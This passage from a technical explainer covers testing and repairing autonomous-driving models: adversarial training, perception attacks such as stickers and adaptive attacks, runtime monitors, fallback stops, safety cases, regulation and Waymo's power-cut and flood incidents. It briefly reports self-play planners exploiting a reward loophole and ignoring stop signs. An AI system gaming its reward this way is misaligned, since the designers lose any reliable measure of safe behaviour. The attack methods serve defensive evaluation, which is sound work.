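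The table shows collision rates on NeuroNCAP after retraining on 50 scenes of each kind, averaged over three training runs:

| Scenes added to the training data | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recoveries after drifting off the line | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Near misses, labelled with the recorded path | 19.1% | 38.8% |
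| Scenes aimed at the other model | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Scenes aimed at this model | 12.2% | 19.2% |

DiffusionDrive gained 18.3 points when retrained on its own failure scenes, but only 6.7 when retrained on SparseDrive's. Failures found in one model may therefore be much less useful for retraining another. Every scene contained a single hostile vehicle and no pedestrians or cyclists, so the gain may not extend to scenes that include them.

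Collision rates from the two studies are not comparable, even though both used NeuroNCAP. Before retraining, SparseDrive crashed in 52.7% of runs in *CriticalScenes* and 28.0% in Seyam and colleagues' tests. The retrained model in *CriticalScenes* crashed about as often as Seyam and colleagues' model did before retraining.

Both teams mixed ordinary recordings into the training data to preserve the model's performance in normal driving. In the study by Seyam and colleagues, synthetic scenes made up about 14% of the samples, and SparseDrive's average path error on ordinary nuScenes recordings rose from 0.61 to 0.67 metres. In the study by Theocharous and colleagues, they made up 48%, and the error rose from 0.61 to 1.09 metres. The studies differ in other ways too, but the comparison is a reason to try a smaller share of synthetic scenes.

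### Adversarial training

To defend a model against altered images, engineers can attack it throughout training. Adversarial training looks for the weights *θ* that minimise the expected worst-case loss:

min over *θ* of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎[ max over ‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + *δ*), *y*) ]

Here *x* is an image, *y* its correct label, *f*_θ the model and *δ* a change no larger than *ε*. The training loop has four steps:

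1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Keep the weights fixed and use an attack such as projected gradient descent to find the change that most increases the loss on each image.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the altered images.
4. Take the next batch and run the attack again, because the weights have changed.

An ordinary training step calculates the gradient once per batch. A ten-step attack adds ten more calculations, so a two-day training run takes about 22 days.

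Adversarial training also usually lowers accuracy on clean images, because the model learns to rely less on cues that an attacker could reverse. Suppose a faint shade of red typically puts stop signs 0.05 above the midpoint between signs and other objects, on a scale from 0 to 1. This shade helps the model recognize stop signs in clean images, but an attacker who can change each value by 0.1 can push it below the midpoint.

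### Four defences tested on OpenPilot and YOLO

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared adversarial training with three other kinds of defence. They tested YOLOv8, set up to detect only stop signs, and the model that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead in OpenPilot, a Level 2 driver-assistance system.

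The researchers attacked both models with random noise, the fast gradient method and Auto-PGD, a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. For stop signs, they also used the RP2 sticker method and SimBA, a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that lower the model's confidence. For distances, they used CAP-Attack, which updates a patch on the vehicle ahead from frame to frame.

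Auto-PGD had the largest effect on the estimated distance. It made vehicles within 20 metres appear 34 metres further away on average, which could cause the car to accelerate towards them. Random noise changed the estimate by only 0.3 metres.

The table shows the average precision for stop signs under four attacks, and the average distance error under Auto-PGD. A negative error means the vehicle appears closer than it is.

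| Defence | Noise | Fast gradient | Auto-PGD | RP2 | Error, 0–20 m | Error, 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 72.7% | 95.1% | 89.0% | 34.5 m | 8.5 m |
| Median blurring | 94.6% | 85.5% | 98.8% | 89.5% | 25.6 m | 2.2 m |
| Random resizing and padding | 83.0% | 75.6% | 93.4% | 87.4% | 5.0 m | −21.3 m |
| Fewer brightness levels | 70.2% | 74.0% | 93.8% | 89.0% | 28.9 m | 0.9 m |
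| Adversarial training, mixed attacks | 90.6% | 88.6% | 87.9% | 82.0% | 5.8 m | 1.5 m |
| Contrastive learning | 79–80% | 76–80% | 91–99% | 90–93% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Diffusion model | 99.5% | 97.8% | 99.5% | 93.7% | 5.0 m | −3.8 m |

Image processing alters each picture before it reaches the model. Median blurring, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, worked well against noise but barely helped against RP2. Random resizing and padding greatly reduced errors at close range, but under every attack it made vehicles 60 to 80 metres away appear more than 20 metres too close, which could cause needless braking. Using fewer brightness levels had little effect on stop-sign detection.

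Chen and colleagues used adversarial training, retraining models on images generated in advance by one attack or a mixture of attacks. Training on the mixture greatly reduced close-range distance errors but lowered average precision for stop signs under Auto-PGD and RP2. The detector trained only on RP2 images did worse, with an average precision of 40.8% under the fast gradient method, compared with 72.7% for the original detector.

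Under plain noise, the distance model trained on the mixture also underestimated the distance to vehicles 60 to 80 metres away by 43 metres. The researchers conclude that the training improved close-range estimates but worsened long-range ones. However, the error in that range was below 2 metres under the other three attacks, so the 43-metre figure needs a repeat test before anyone relies on it.

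Contrastive learning trains a model to represent altered versions of the same image similarly and different images differently. It raised average precision under fast gradient method attacks, but the share of signs the detector found fell from 61% to 52–59%. Average precision covers all confidence thresholds, so it can rise even when the detector misses more signs at the threshold in use.

The diffusion model, an image generator that redraws each picture to remove the attack, gave the best results for stop signs, but it made distant vehicles appear 4 to 5 metres too close. It also took one to two seconds per image, in which time a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 metres. Image processing took about 20 milliseconds, and the retrained models needed no extra time.

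Chen and colleagues favour adversarial training, especially on mixed attacks, but their evidence is limited. Auto-PGD harmed stop-sign detection less than random noise did, although a well-tuned gradient attack should do more damage than noise of the same size. They also appear to have tested the retrained models on attack images computed for the original models. They report no clean-image results for the adversarially trained models, so any loss of accuracy on ordinary images is unknown.

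### Attacking the defence

An adaptive attack includes the defence in its search. If the defence resizes images at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random sizes. Rounding brightness values blocks the gradient, because a tiny change usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the attacker can skip the rounding when calculating the gradient and apply it when checking whether the image fools the model. If the model has been retrained, the attacker computes new images with the new weights.

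In *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2026) combined several defences for a car with a mid-range and a long-range camera. Their system filters the images, uses the less uncertain of the two cameras' answers, and takes a vote over consecutive frames. This reduced the attack success rate from 37.4% to 18.2%, and they also report a reduction against adaptive attacks. Because the system chooses the less uncertain answer, testers should include an attack that makes one camera's answer wrong but confident, which may cause the system to discard a correct answer from the other camera.

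### What randomised smoothing can guarantee

Even if every adaptive attack tried so far fails, a better one might succeed. Certified robustness replaces the search for attacks with a proof that no change to the input below a certain size can alter the model's answer.

Randomised smoothing is one way to obtain such a proof. A program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation *σ* to each, and classifies them all. The final answer is the most common label. If that label's true share is at least *p*, and *p* is more than half, no change smaller than *R* can alter the answer:

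*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and the size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The proof works because a small change to the image barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap.

Suppose *σ* is 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the model labels 990 of 1,000 noisy copies "stop sign". Allowing for sampling error, *p* is at least about 98%, which gives *R* = 0.25 × 2.05 = 0.51. If an attacker changed every value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels by the same amount, the guarantee would cover changes of only up to 0.0013, about a third of one brightness step. A sticker that covers 20 by 20 pixels and changes each value there by 0.5 makes a change of size 17, more than 30 times the limit. Classifying 1,000 copies of every frame would also be too slow for most cars.

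The guarantee doesn't cover a flood, which changes far more of the image than a sticker does. The car also needs to respond differently to a flooded road, but the guarantee only ensures that the model's output stays the same. It doesn't ensure that the output is correct, so it can't help with a new sign design. A model trained on American roads might label Japan's triangular stop sign "yield" because American yield signs have the same shape. Smoothing could then certify "yield" for every nearby image.

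### Training a planner in hostile traffic

A planner can also train against an attacker that controls another vehicle. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents ADV-0, which trains the two alternately. The attacker proposes several paths and favours those that most reduce the planner's reward, which covers progress and comfort as well as safety. The planner then trains against these paths, and the attacker adapts to the improved planner. The attacker stays close to a model of ordinary traffic so that its driving remains plausible.

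The researchers tested the planners on unmodified Waymo recordings in a simulator, and against attackers from several methods. CAT is an earlier method whose attacker only tries to cause collisions. The table shows the share of runs with a crash, averaged over six training algorithms:

| Test traffic | Trained on recorded traffic | Trained with CAT | Trained with ADV-0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded, unmodified | 20.9% | 18.3% | 15.9% |
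| CAT's attacks | 36.8% | 31.3% | 27.1% |
| Attacks from another method, SAGE | 33.9% | 30.7% | 26.3% |
| ADV-0's attacks | 37.4% | 33.2% | 28.9% |

Training with ADV-0 reduced crashes in ordinary traffic and against attackers the planner had not trained against. The planners were still far from roadworthy. They crashed in about one of every six ordinary runs, although some of those crashes may have happened because the recorded vehicles could not react. The tests also did not use camera images, so they did not measure perception. Always choosing the most harmful path gave worse results than choosing harmful paths with some randomness, probably because it overwhelmed the planner early in training.

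The planner can't learn to avoid a crash that no driver could avoid. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) therefore trains its attacker to prefer situations that an expert program can survive, which reduced the number of unsurvivable situations from 606 to 20. But the expert knows in advance where the other vehicles will go. A real car has to observe their movements first, so it may be unable to escape some situations that the expert survives.

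Another option is self-play, which trains the planner against copies of itself, as in NOMAD. *TerraZero* (2026) reports that a planner trained only this way outscored specialised planners on a closed-loop benchmark with reacting traffic. In six closed-loop tests, however, *DriveZero* (2026) found that self-play had no consistent advantage over training a single car.

Self-play can also teach planners bad habits. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), planners trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, ignored stop signs, exploited a loophole in the reward at traffic lights and relied too heavily on other cars to cooperate. Testers should therefore include traffic that is not controlled by copies of the planner.

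### Checking the repair

A model that passes the scenes it trained on may have memorised them. Theocharous and colleagues guarded against this by putting all versions of each street in the same set, either training or test, but both sets contained the same three types of danger. A stricter test is to leave a whole family of failures out of training, such as vehicles pulling out of side streets, and measure whether training on the other families improves the model's performance on it.

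The held-out failures also should not be used to choose which version of the model to keep. SparseDrive's closed-loop results were best after the second of five rounds of retraining, and Theocharous and colleagues reported that version. If they used NeuroNCAP to choose it, the 28.2% collision rate is probably somewhat too low.

Engineers then need to rerun every slice, including those that worked before. UniAD's results on NeuroNCAP show why:

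| Danger | Collision rate before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle | 33.1% | 23.1% | −10.0 points |
| Oncoming vehicle | 90.2% | 94.0% | +3.8 points |
| Vehicle from the side | 76.8% | 78.4% | +1.6 points |
| Average, equal weights | 66.7% | 65.2% | −1.5 points |
| Average, 60% oncoming and 20% each of the others | 76.1% | 76.7% | +0.6 points |

The benchmark weights the three dangers equally, so the improvement with stationary vehicles outweighs the other changes. If 60% of the dangers on the road were oncoming vehicles, the retraining would raise the average collision rate. Head-on crashes also tend to be more severe, so a developer might reject this update even if it lowered the average.

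Small changes may be due to chance, so engineers should run the old model more than once. Comparing the old and new models scenario by scenario also helps. If the new model passes 30 scenarios that the old one failed but fails 10 that the old one passed, the total improves by 20, but engineers have 10 new failures to examine. They should also repeat the search for failures on the new model, including adaptive attacks, because it may have different weaknesses.

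Finally, engineers should look for faults that the original tests did not measure, such as needless braking. A car that brakes for everything can score well on a benchmark made up entirely of dangerous scenes. When Seyam and colleagues used maximum braking as the training label for every scripted scene, DiffusionDrive's collision rate was 33.1%, not much worse than the 30.8% with computed escape paths.

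Excessive caution is easier to see in unmodified traffic. In *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025), planners trained with CAT drove 22% slower in unmodified traffic than planners trained with SAGE, and completed 67% of the route, while SAGE planners completed 77%. The collision rates, 18% for CAT and 16% for SAGE, were too close to show a difference, so the slower driving brought no clear gain in safety.

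The same check applies to perception. If engineers retrain a detector to find stop signs under stickers, it may also start to detect stop signs on red advertisements. They should test the retrained detector in a car driving past ordinary shopfronts, billboards and lorries, and count how often the car brakes hard for no reason. Regulators have questioned whether some software recalls fixed the original fault, so developers also need to keep the failed scenarios and show the results on them from before and after the update.

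## Recognising unfamiliar conditions while driving and stopping safely

Retraining fixes only failures that somebody has found, so a car will still meet conditions that no test included. If the car can recognise such a condition, it can slow down, ask for help or stop. Developers need evidence that the car recognises unfamiliar conditions reliably and that its response doesn't create a new danger.

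### What a monitor can check

A runtime monitor is software that checks the driving model during a trip. The simplest kind compares measured conditions with the limits in the written operational design domain (ODD). It misses hazards that the ODD doesn't list, such as the lorry carrying a stop sign. The ODD may also permit conditions that are missing from the training data, such as light rain at night.

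Another way to recognise unfamiliar conditions is to look for disagreement between sensors or models. A lidar may detect an object where the camera detects none, or several separately trained models may plan different paths for the same scene. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes an earlier system, SODA-MPC, that switches to a more cautious controller when such models disagree too much. Comparing sensors or models fails when they all make the same mistake, as a camera and a lidar may in fog.

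A monitor can also measure how far a frame is from the training data. The driving model turns each frame *x* into a list of numbers *φ*(*x*), and the monitor finds the *k* training frames whose lists are closest:

*s*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σᵢ ‖*φ*(*x*) − *φ*(*x*ᵢ)‖²

It raises an alarm if *s*(*x*) exceeds a threshold. In *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) instead use the distance from a single average of clean images. They set the threshold so that a chosen share of clean images exceeds it, and warn that a different camera may need a new threshold.

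Reconstruction error is the difference between an input and the version a network produces by compressing and then rebuilding it. Engineers train the network on ordinary driving, so it should rebuild ordinary inputs accurately and unfamiliar ones badly. The error is used as the alarm score.

A monitor that flags unfamiliar scenes can raise an alarm over something harmless, such as a new style of bus shelter, and miss a danger in a familiar scene. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, give the example of a street with parked cars, where a child may run out. The training data contain many such streets, so the monitor is unlikely to raise an alarm.

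### How often the monitors are right

The detection rate is the share of unfamiliar cases in which the monitor raises an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of familiar cases in which it does. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both rates, so testers often set the threshold to give a 95% detection rate and report the resulting false-alarm rate.

Becker and colleagues measured how often their monitor scored a degraded image higher than a clean one, where chance would give 50%. It did so about 97% of the time for the strongest synthetic damage. On one set of real recordings, the rate was 77% in dense fog, 79% in heavy rain and 69% in heavy snow. Adding synthetic weather to the monitor's training raised these rates to between 72 and 87%.

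Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, tested whether a lidar detector's internal activity reveals that it has missed something. They used 6,019 frames from nuScenes. In 918 of them, the detector had missed at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the car. The table shows their best monitor, with the last column calculated from these counts:

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Share of alarms that are right |
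|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 90% | 64.2% | 20% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

At 95% detection, an alarm carries little information, because the detector missed something in 15% of all frames anyway. A monitor based on distance from error-free training frames did worse, with 87.4% false alarms. The detector's own confidence did worse than chance, probably because frames with a missed object tend to be crowded, and the detector is usually confident about something in a crowd. These results are for missed objects, which can occur in familiar scenes, so a monitor for unfamiliar conditions might do better or worse.

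### Why most alarms would be false

Even a much better monitor would raise mostly false alarms if unfamiliar conditions are rare. Suppose 1 road segment in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and a monitor has a detection rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In a million segments, it detects 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raises 49,995 false alarms on the rest. Only 95 of 50,090 alarms are right, or about 1 in 500. In general, if a share *u* of segments is unfamiliar, the detection rate is *d* and the false-alarm rate is *f*, the share of alarms that are right is

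*P*(unfamiliar | alarm) = *du* / (*du* + *f*(1 − *u*))

For half the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 familiar segment in 10,500.

If each segment is 100 metres long, the car has a false alarm every 2 kilometres, or every four minutes at 30 km/h. Stopping at every alarm makes sense only if driving on through an unfamiliar segment does, on average, more than 500 times as much harm as a needless stop.

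### Longer observation and milder responses

If a monitor took three independent readings of each segment and raised an alarm only when all three indicated unfamiliar conditions, its detection rate would fall to 86% and its false-alarm rate to 0.0125%. About 41% of its alarms would then be correct.

Real readings are far from independent. Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, tested monitors that warn of collisions in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, running in CARLA. Their own monitor, FusionMonitor, learns from simulated crashes and reads the messages between Apollo's modules. They compared it with a monitor that uses reconstruction error on the same messages. Both had thresholds meant to give false alarms in 5% of frames. The table shows 75 motorway drives with cars cutting in, using counts worked out from the published precision and recall:

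| Monitor | Frames needed for an alarm | Crashes with an alarm | Safe drives with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| FusionMonitor | 1 | 25 of 25 | 42 of 50 |
| FusionMonitor | 3 in a row | 25 of 25 | 39 of 50 |
| Reconstruction error | 1 | 24 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| Reconstruction error | 3 in a row | 18 of 25 | 43 of 50 |

A false-alarm target of 5% per frame still produced an alarm in most safe drives, because each drive had hundreds of frames. Requiring three flagged frames in a row barely reduced false alarms for FusionMonitor. If errors had been independent between frames, this rule would have left only about six safe drives with an alarm. But at 20 frames a second, three frames span a tenth of a second, in which the scene hardly changes. The figures also overstate how well the reconstruction monitor detected crashes, because an alarm at any point in a drive counted as a detection. The monitor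 raised an alarm in only 11% of the frames from the last three seconds before a collision.

Yatbaz and colleagues found that using eight frames over 3.5 seconds instead of a single frame reduced one version's false alarms from 82.6% to 77.4% at 95% detection. That gain is small for the delay the longer window could cause. In Cheng and colleagues' junction tests, FusionMonitor's median warning came 2.8 seconds before the collision. At a steady 50 km/h, a car covers 39 metres in that time, and it needs 31 metres to stop under the braking assumptions used earlier, which leaves only about half a second for further observation.

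The car can slow down when it has weak evidence that conditions are unfamiliar, and stop only when the evidence is strong. Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h shortens the stopping distance from 31 to 21 metres and does little harm if the alarm is false. The system in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) switches from learned perception to a conventional program when a scene looks unfamiliar, and records the scene for later training. The mild response has to suit the problem, though. Slowing down gives the car more time to detect a cyclist in fog, but it doesn't help if the model will misread a sign at any speed.

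### Stopping as a last resort

If the car can't continue safely even in a restricted mode, it has to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) argues that developers can't prevent every departure from the ODD on open roads, so they have to show that the car responds properly when one happens. The car has to measure the conditions correctly, recognise that they are outside the limits, and then carry out the stopping manoeuvre. If any of these steps fails, the car keeps driving in conditions it wasn't designed for.

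"Minimal" means the lowest risk the car can achieve, which may still be high. Stopping in the lane is quickest but leaves the car blocking traffic. Suppose it stops just beyond a motorway bend, and a driver approaching from behind at 108 km/h first sees it from 80 metres away. If that driver reacts in 0.75 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², they will hit the car at 52 km/h. Moving to the hard shoulder first would avoid this, but the car would have to change lanes using perception that the monitor has just flagged as unreliable. Driving on to a car park takes longest and relies on that perception most.

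The car may also have passed the safest place to stop by the time it raises an alarm. *AutoAgent0* describes an earlier planner, Fallback-Safe MPC, that keeps a fallback possible throughout the drive. For example, such a planner wouldn't enter a junction it couldn't clear.

Better detection doesn't help if the fallback is too weak. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analysed the cases in which its monitored car still failed to complete its task. It lists 30 in which the fallback started but was insufficient, and 9 in which detection was late or absent.

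Stopped cars can block traffic even when nobody hits them. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported that several Waymo cars caused traffic jams in San Francisco that November because they couldn't get through flooded streets. A power cut in the city had stopped many more eleven months earlier.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's cars can ask for remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere answers a question about the scene while the car's software stays in control. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm that they may proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that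 day, but they sent requests faster than the staff could answer them.

Waymo (2026) said in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 pm, and some cars stood at dark junctions while they waited for an answer. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 pm.

The filing counts 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car couldn't proceed without outside help. More than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the rest. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion, so dividing them by the number of dark signals wouldn't give a failure rate. Waymo also doesn't disclose how long the stops lasted, and the count doesn't distinguish a two-minute stop from a forty-minute one.

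The city's records show some of the consequences. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for itself and the fire, police and emergency departments, lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Stopped cars also held up seven public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes. The agency considers these counts incomplete because its staff put helping people ahead of paperwork, and it says the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut.

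Waymo told the commission that its cars had no notable problems at dark signals in the first hours. The city's records show that a Waymo car was already in the way when firefighters reached the substation at 2:20 pm, though this doesn't directly contradict Waymo's account. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. The suspension evidently didn't clear the streets, since the cars still had to park or return to a depot.

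City dispatchers also struggled to reach the company. Their 31 calls to Waymo's emergency line took 2 hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reported that about 70 people were on duty at any time to help the whole fleet. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) put the fleet at more than 2,500 cars. CBS News also said the cars had lost their mobile connection. Waymo's two accounts don't mention this and attribute the delays to the number of requests.

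It is sensible for one car to ask a person about a junction it is unsure of, but this failed here because the power cut made many cars ask at once. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars ask less often. These changes should help in another power cut, but an earthquake or a flood would lead cars to send different kinds of requests.

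### Testing the fallback

Testers trigger the fallback deliberately in every part of the operational design domain (ODD), because they can't wait for a real emergency to find out whether it works. They send the car false alarms in a tunnel, on a bridge, halfway through a roundabout and in the middle lane of a motorway at night, first in simulation and then, where it is safe, on a track. They should also recreate the condition that would cause the alarm, since a car that stops because of fog has to find the hard shoulder in fog.

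For each run, the tester measures the time from the start of the problem until the car is stationary in an acceptable place. Suppose a car at 100 km/h takes 2 seconds to raise an alarm and then brakes gently at 2 m/s². It stops after about 16 seconds and 250 metres. If it instead drives at 40 km/h to a lay-by 800 metres away, it takes more than a minute. Testers should record the slowest runs as well as the average, how many cars stopped in a junction or blocked a lane, and how long each took to move again.

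They also need to load the remote-assistance service. Suppose 70 people each take 30 seconds per request, which lets them answer 140 requests a minute. Suppose also that each car asks for help after every four minutes of driving, as it would if it asked about every false alarm in the earlier example. With 400 cars, hardly anyone waits. With 800 cars, each car gets an answer only once every 5.7 minutes on average. It spends 4 of those minutes driving and half a minute being helped, so it waits for 1.2 minutes. With 1,600 cars, the wait is almost 7 minutes, nearly six times as long. A service that copes easily with today's fleet could therefore fail soon after an expansion.

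A load test can replay the requests from the power cut with more cars and fewer staff, and cut the mobile connection to some of the cars. Testers should check what a car does when nobody answers, especially whether it waits inside the junction or somewhere it blocks no one. The simulated cars should share the same streets, because Stanford CIS observed that some robotaxis were blocking others during the power cut. Staff may therefore need to release the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if they handle each car separately.

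The test should also include calls to the emergency line from people who need a car moved immediately. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans suited to each fleet's size, and to have companies test those plans with city agencies, on paper and on the road.

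## Deciding on release and learning from failures on the road

By this stage, a developer has miss rates for each slice, attack success rates, simulated crashes and stopping times. To decide whether the car may carry passengers, the developer combines these results in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer breaks this broad claim into smaller, checkable claims and, for each one, gives the evidence, the assumptions and the findings that would defeat it.

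UL 4600, a voluntary American standard first published in 2020, lists what such an argument must address. It doesn't require particular tests or set a pass mark. Developers choose their own measures, justify them and have an independent assessor examine the case. They also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements from the road that would reveal a mistake in the argument.

### A claim about standing water

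Suppose the developer of a driverless taxi claims that, within its operational design domain (ODD), the taxi does not drive into standing water that it can't cross safely. The safety case might divide the claim like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxis stay away from roads that are about to flood | Rain gauges, flood maps, past road closures | The warning arrives before the water | A storm faster than the forecast, or a burst water main |
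| The car detects water early enough to stop | Detection distances on real flooded roads, by day and night | Those roads resemble the ones in service | Still, dark water that looks like wet tarmac |
| The car stops for water of unknown depth | Closed-loop runs at every permitted speed | No other goal outranks stopping | One drive into water that the car had detected |
| The car then waits somewhere safe | Fallback tests in heavy rain | The refuge is dry | A car park that floods too |

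The evidence for release has to match the speed of the road. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, a car needs 21 metres to stop from 25 mph and 49 metres from 40 mph. If the detector first recognises the water at 35 metres, the car stops in time from 25 mph, but from 40 mph it enters the water at about 24 mph even if it brakes as hard as it can.

The depth of water on a road is harder to measure than the distance to it, because cameras and lidar mostly detect the surface. A stored map of the road's height can help, because standing water is level. If the road dips 40 centimetres below the water's edge, the water is about 40 centimetres deep at the lowest point. This estimate fails if the water is flowing or has washed the road away, so the safer rule is to stop unless the car has good evidence that the water is shallow.

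Even a perfect test record doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. Suppose the taxi approaches a flooded stretch of test track 60 times and always stops. By the 3/*n* rule, its failure rate could still be as high as 5%. If the fleet came across 200 floods a year, it might drive into 10 of them. If weather limits kept the taxis away from 90% of those floods, that number would fall to one.

That last step assumes the two protections fail independently, which is doubtful. A sudden cloudburst can arrive before the warning and also hide the water behind rain and spray. The floods that the weather limits miss are therefore likely to be the hardest to detect, so the 60 approaches should take place in heavy rain.

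### What regulators require before release

An outside authority may also have to accept the argument. The requirements differ widely between jurisdictions:

| | Status in December 2026 | Driving conditions and simulation | Audit | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN | Regulation 157 covers Level 3 on motorways; a broader regulation can't take effect before about January 2027 | Under the broader draft, developers justify their scenarios and show that their simulator is credible | Safety management and the safety case, under the draft | Regulation 155, in force since 2021 |
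| EU | Regulation 2022/1426 covers driverless vehicles | Scenarios drawn from the ODD; simulation counts if the developer shows it is credible | Safety management system | UN Regulation 155 |
| Great Britain | Automated Vehicles Act passed in 2024; main approval scheme planned for the second half of 2027 | Detailed rules due with the main scheme | Due with the main scheme | Accepts approvals under UN Regulation 155 |
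| China | Pilot programme for individual Level 3 and 4 models | Simulation, track and road tests | The developer's ability to manage safety | National standard GB 44495, for new models since January 2026 |
| US | No federal approval before release | No federal test of driving ability | None at federal level | Voluntary federal guidance |

A UN working party agreed the broader draft in January 2026 and sent it for a vote in June. UN regulations take at least six months to enter into force after adoption, so if adopted then, it would take effect in January 2027 at the earliest. Countries apply UN regulations through a 1958 agreement that neither the US nor China has joined. The EU regulation originally allowed only 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, and in 2025 the European Commission announced plans to relax that limit. China's industry ministry approved its first two Level 3 models in December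 2025.

None of these rules sets the share of an ODD that tests must cover. The developer describes the domain and derives scenarios from it, and the authority judges whether those scenarios are sufficient. If both overlook a hazard, the authority can approve the car without a test for it.

Authorities can't rely on mileage alone either. The EU regulation gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of driving. By the 3/*n* rule, a fleet would need to drive 30 million hours without a death to support the claim that it meets this limit, so approval has to rest largely on simulation, audits and argument.

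UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to run a cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type and test their protections. It may not cover a sticker on a stop sign, because it defines cybersecurity as protection against threats to electrical or electronic components, and placing a sticker doesn't involve breaking into one. China's standard concentrates on communications, software updates and data. A developer could therefore satisfy either without running the physical attacks described earlier, unless its own risk assessment included them.

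In the United States, manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and lights. States such as California also require their own permits. NHTSA can investigate a defect and press for a recall, and companies have to report certain crashes. Outsiders therefore learn about many failures of driving software from recall documents. For a company like Waymo, which owns its cars, a recall usually means a software update or a restriction on where the cars drive.

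### Water that the car had detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and slowed but drove on. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reported that the flood swept the car into a creek. EVwire (2026) adds that another empty Waymo car had to be recovered from high water earlier that month.

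Waymo's software recognised floodwater and reacted to it, so the condition was on Waymo's list. But the car made the wrong decision about water it had detected, which would defeat the third claim in the example safety case. Waymo says the defect occurs only on faster roads, but it left the space for the cause blank in its filing. The planner may have treated stopping in fast traffic as the greater danger, but the filing does not confirm this.

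It is also unknown whether Waymo had tested this decision. Its February announcement of the Waymo World Model included a simulated flooded cul-de-sac, but that demonstration doesn't establish which floods Waymo used in testing. Success in a cul-de-sac would also be weak evidence of how the car would behave on a flooded 40 mph road.

Waymo restricted its service on the day of the incident. It used weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This interim remedy narrowed the ODD but did not correct the faulty decision. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

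The restriction failed within a month. On 20 May, storms flooded streets in Atlanta and an empty Waymo car got stuck. A passenger in another Waymo car told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) that it first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety in a church car park that was flooded. Waymo said the flooding came before the official flash-flood advisory, although the company also uses other weather information. It did not answer the newspaper's question about floods with other causes, such as a burst water main. Waymo then halted service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. Service in San Antonio was already paused.

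Service in San Antonio resumed in September and opened to all riders on 14 October. KSAT's *Waymo launches fully autonomous ride-hailing service in San Antonio* (2026) says the updates made during the pause included the ability to detect floodwater. But the car in April had already detected the water, so better detection alone would not fix the fault. The most useful evidence would be how many floods the cars have detected since the updates and how many of those floods they entered.

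### School buses before and after the repair

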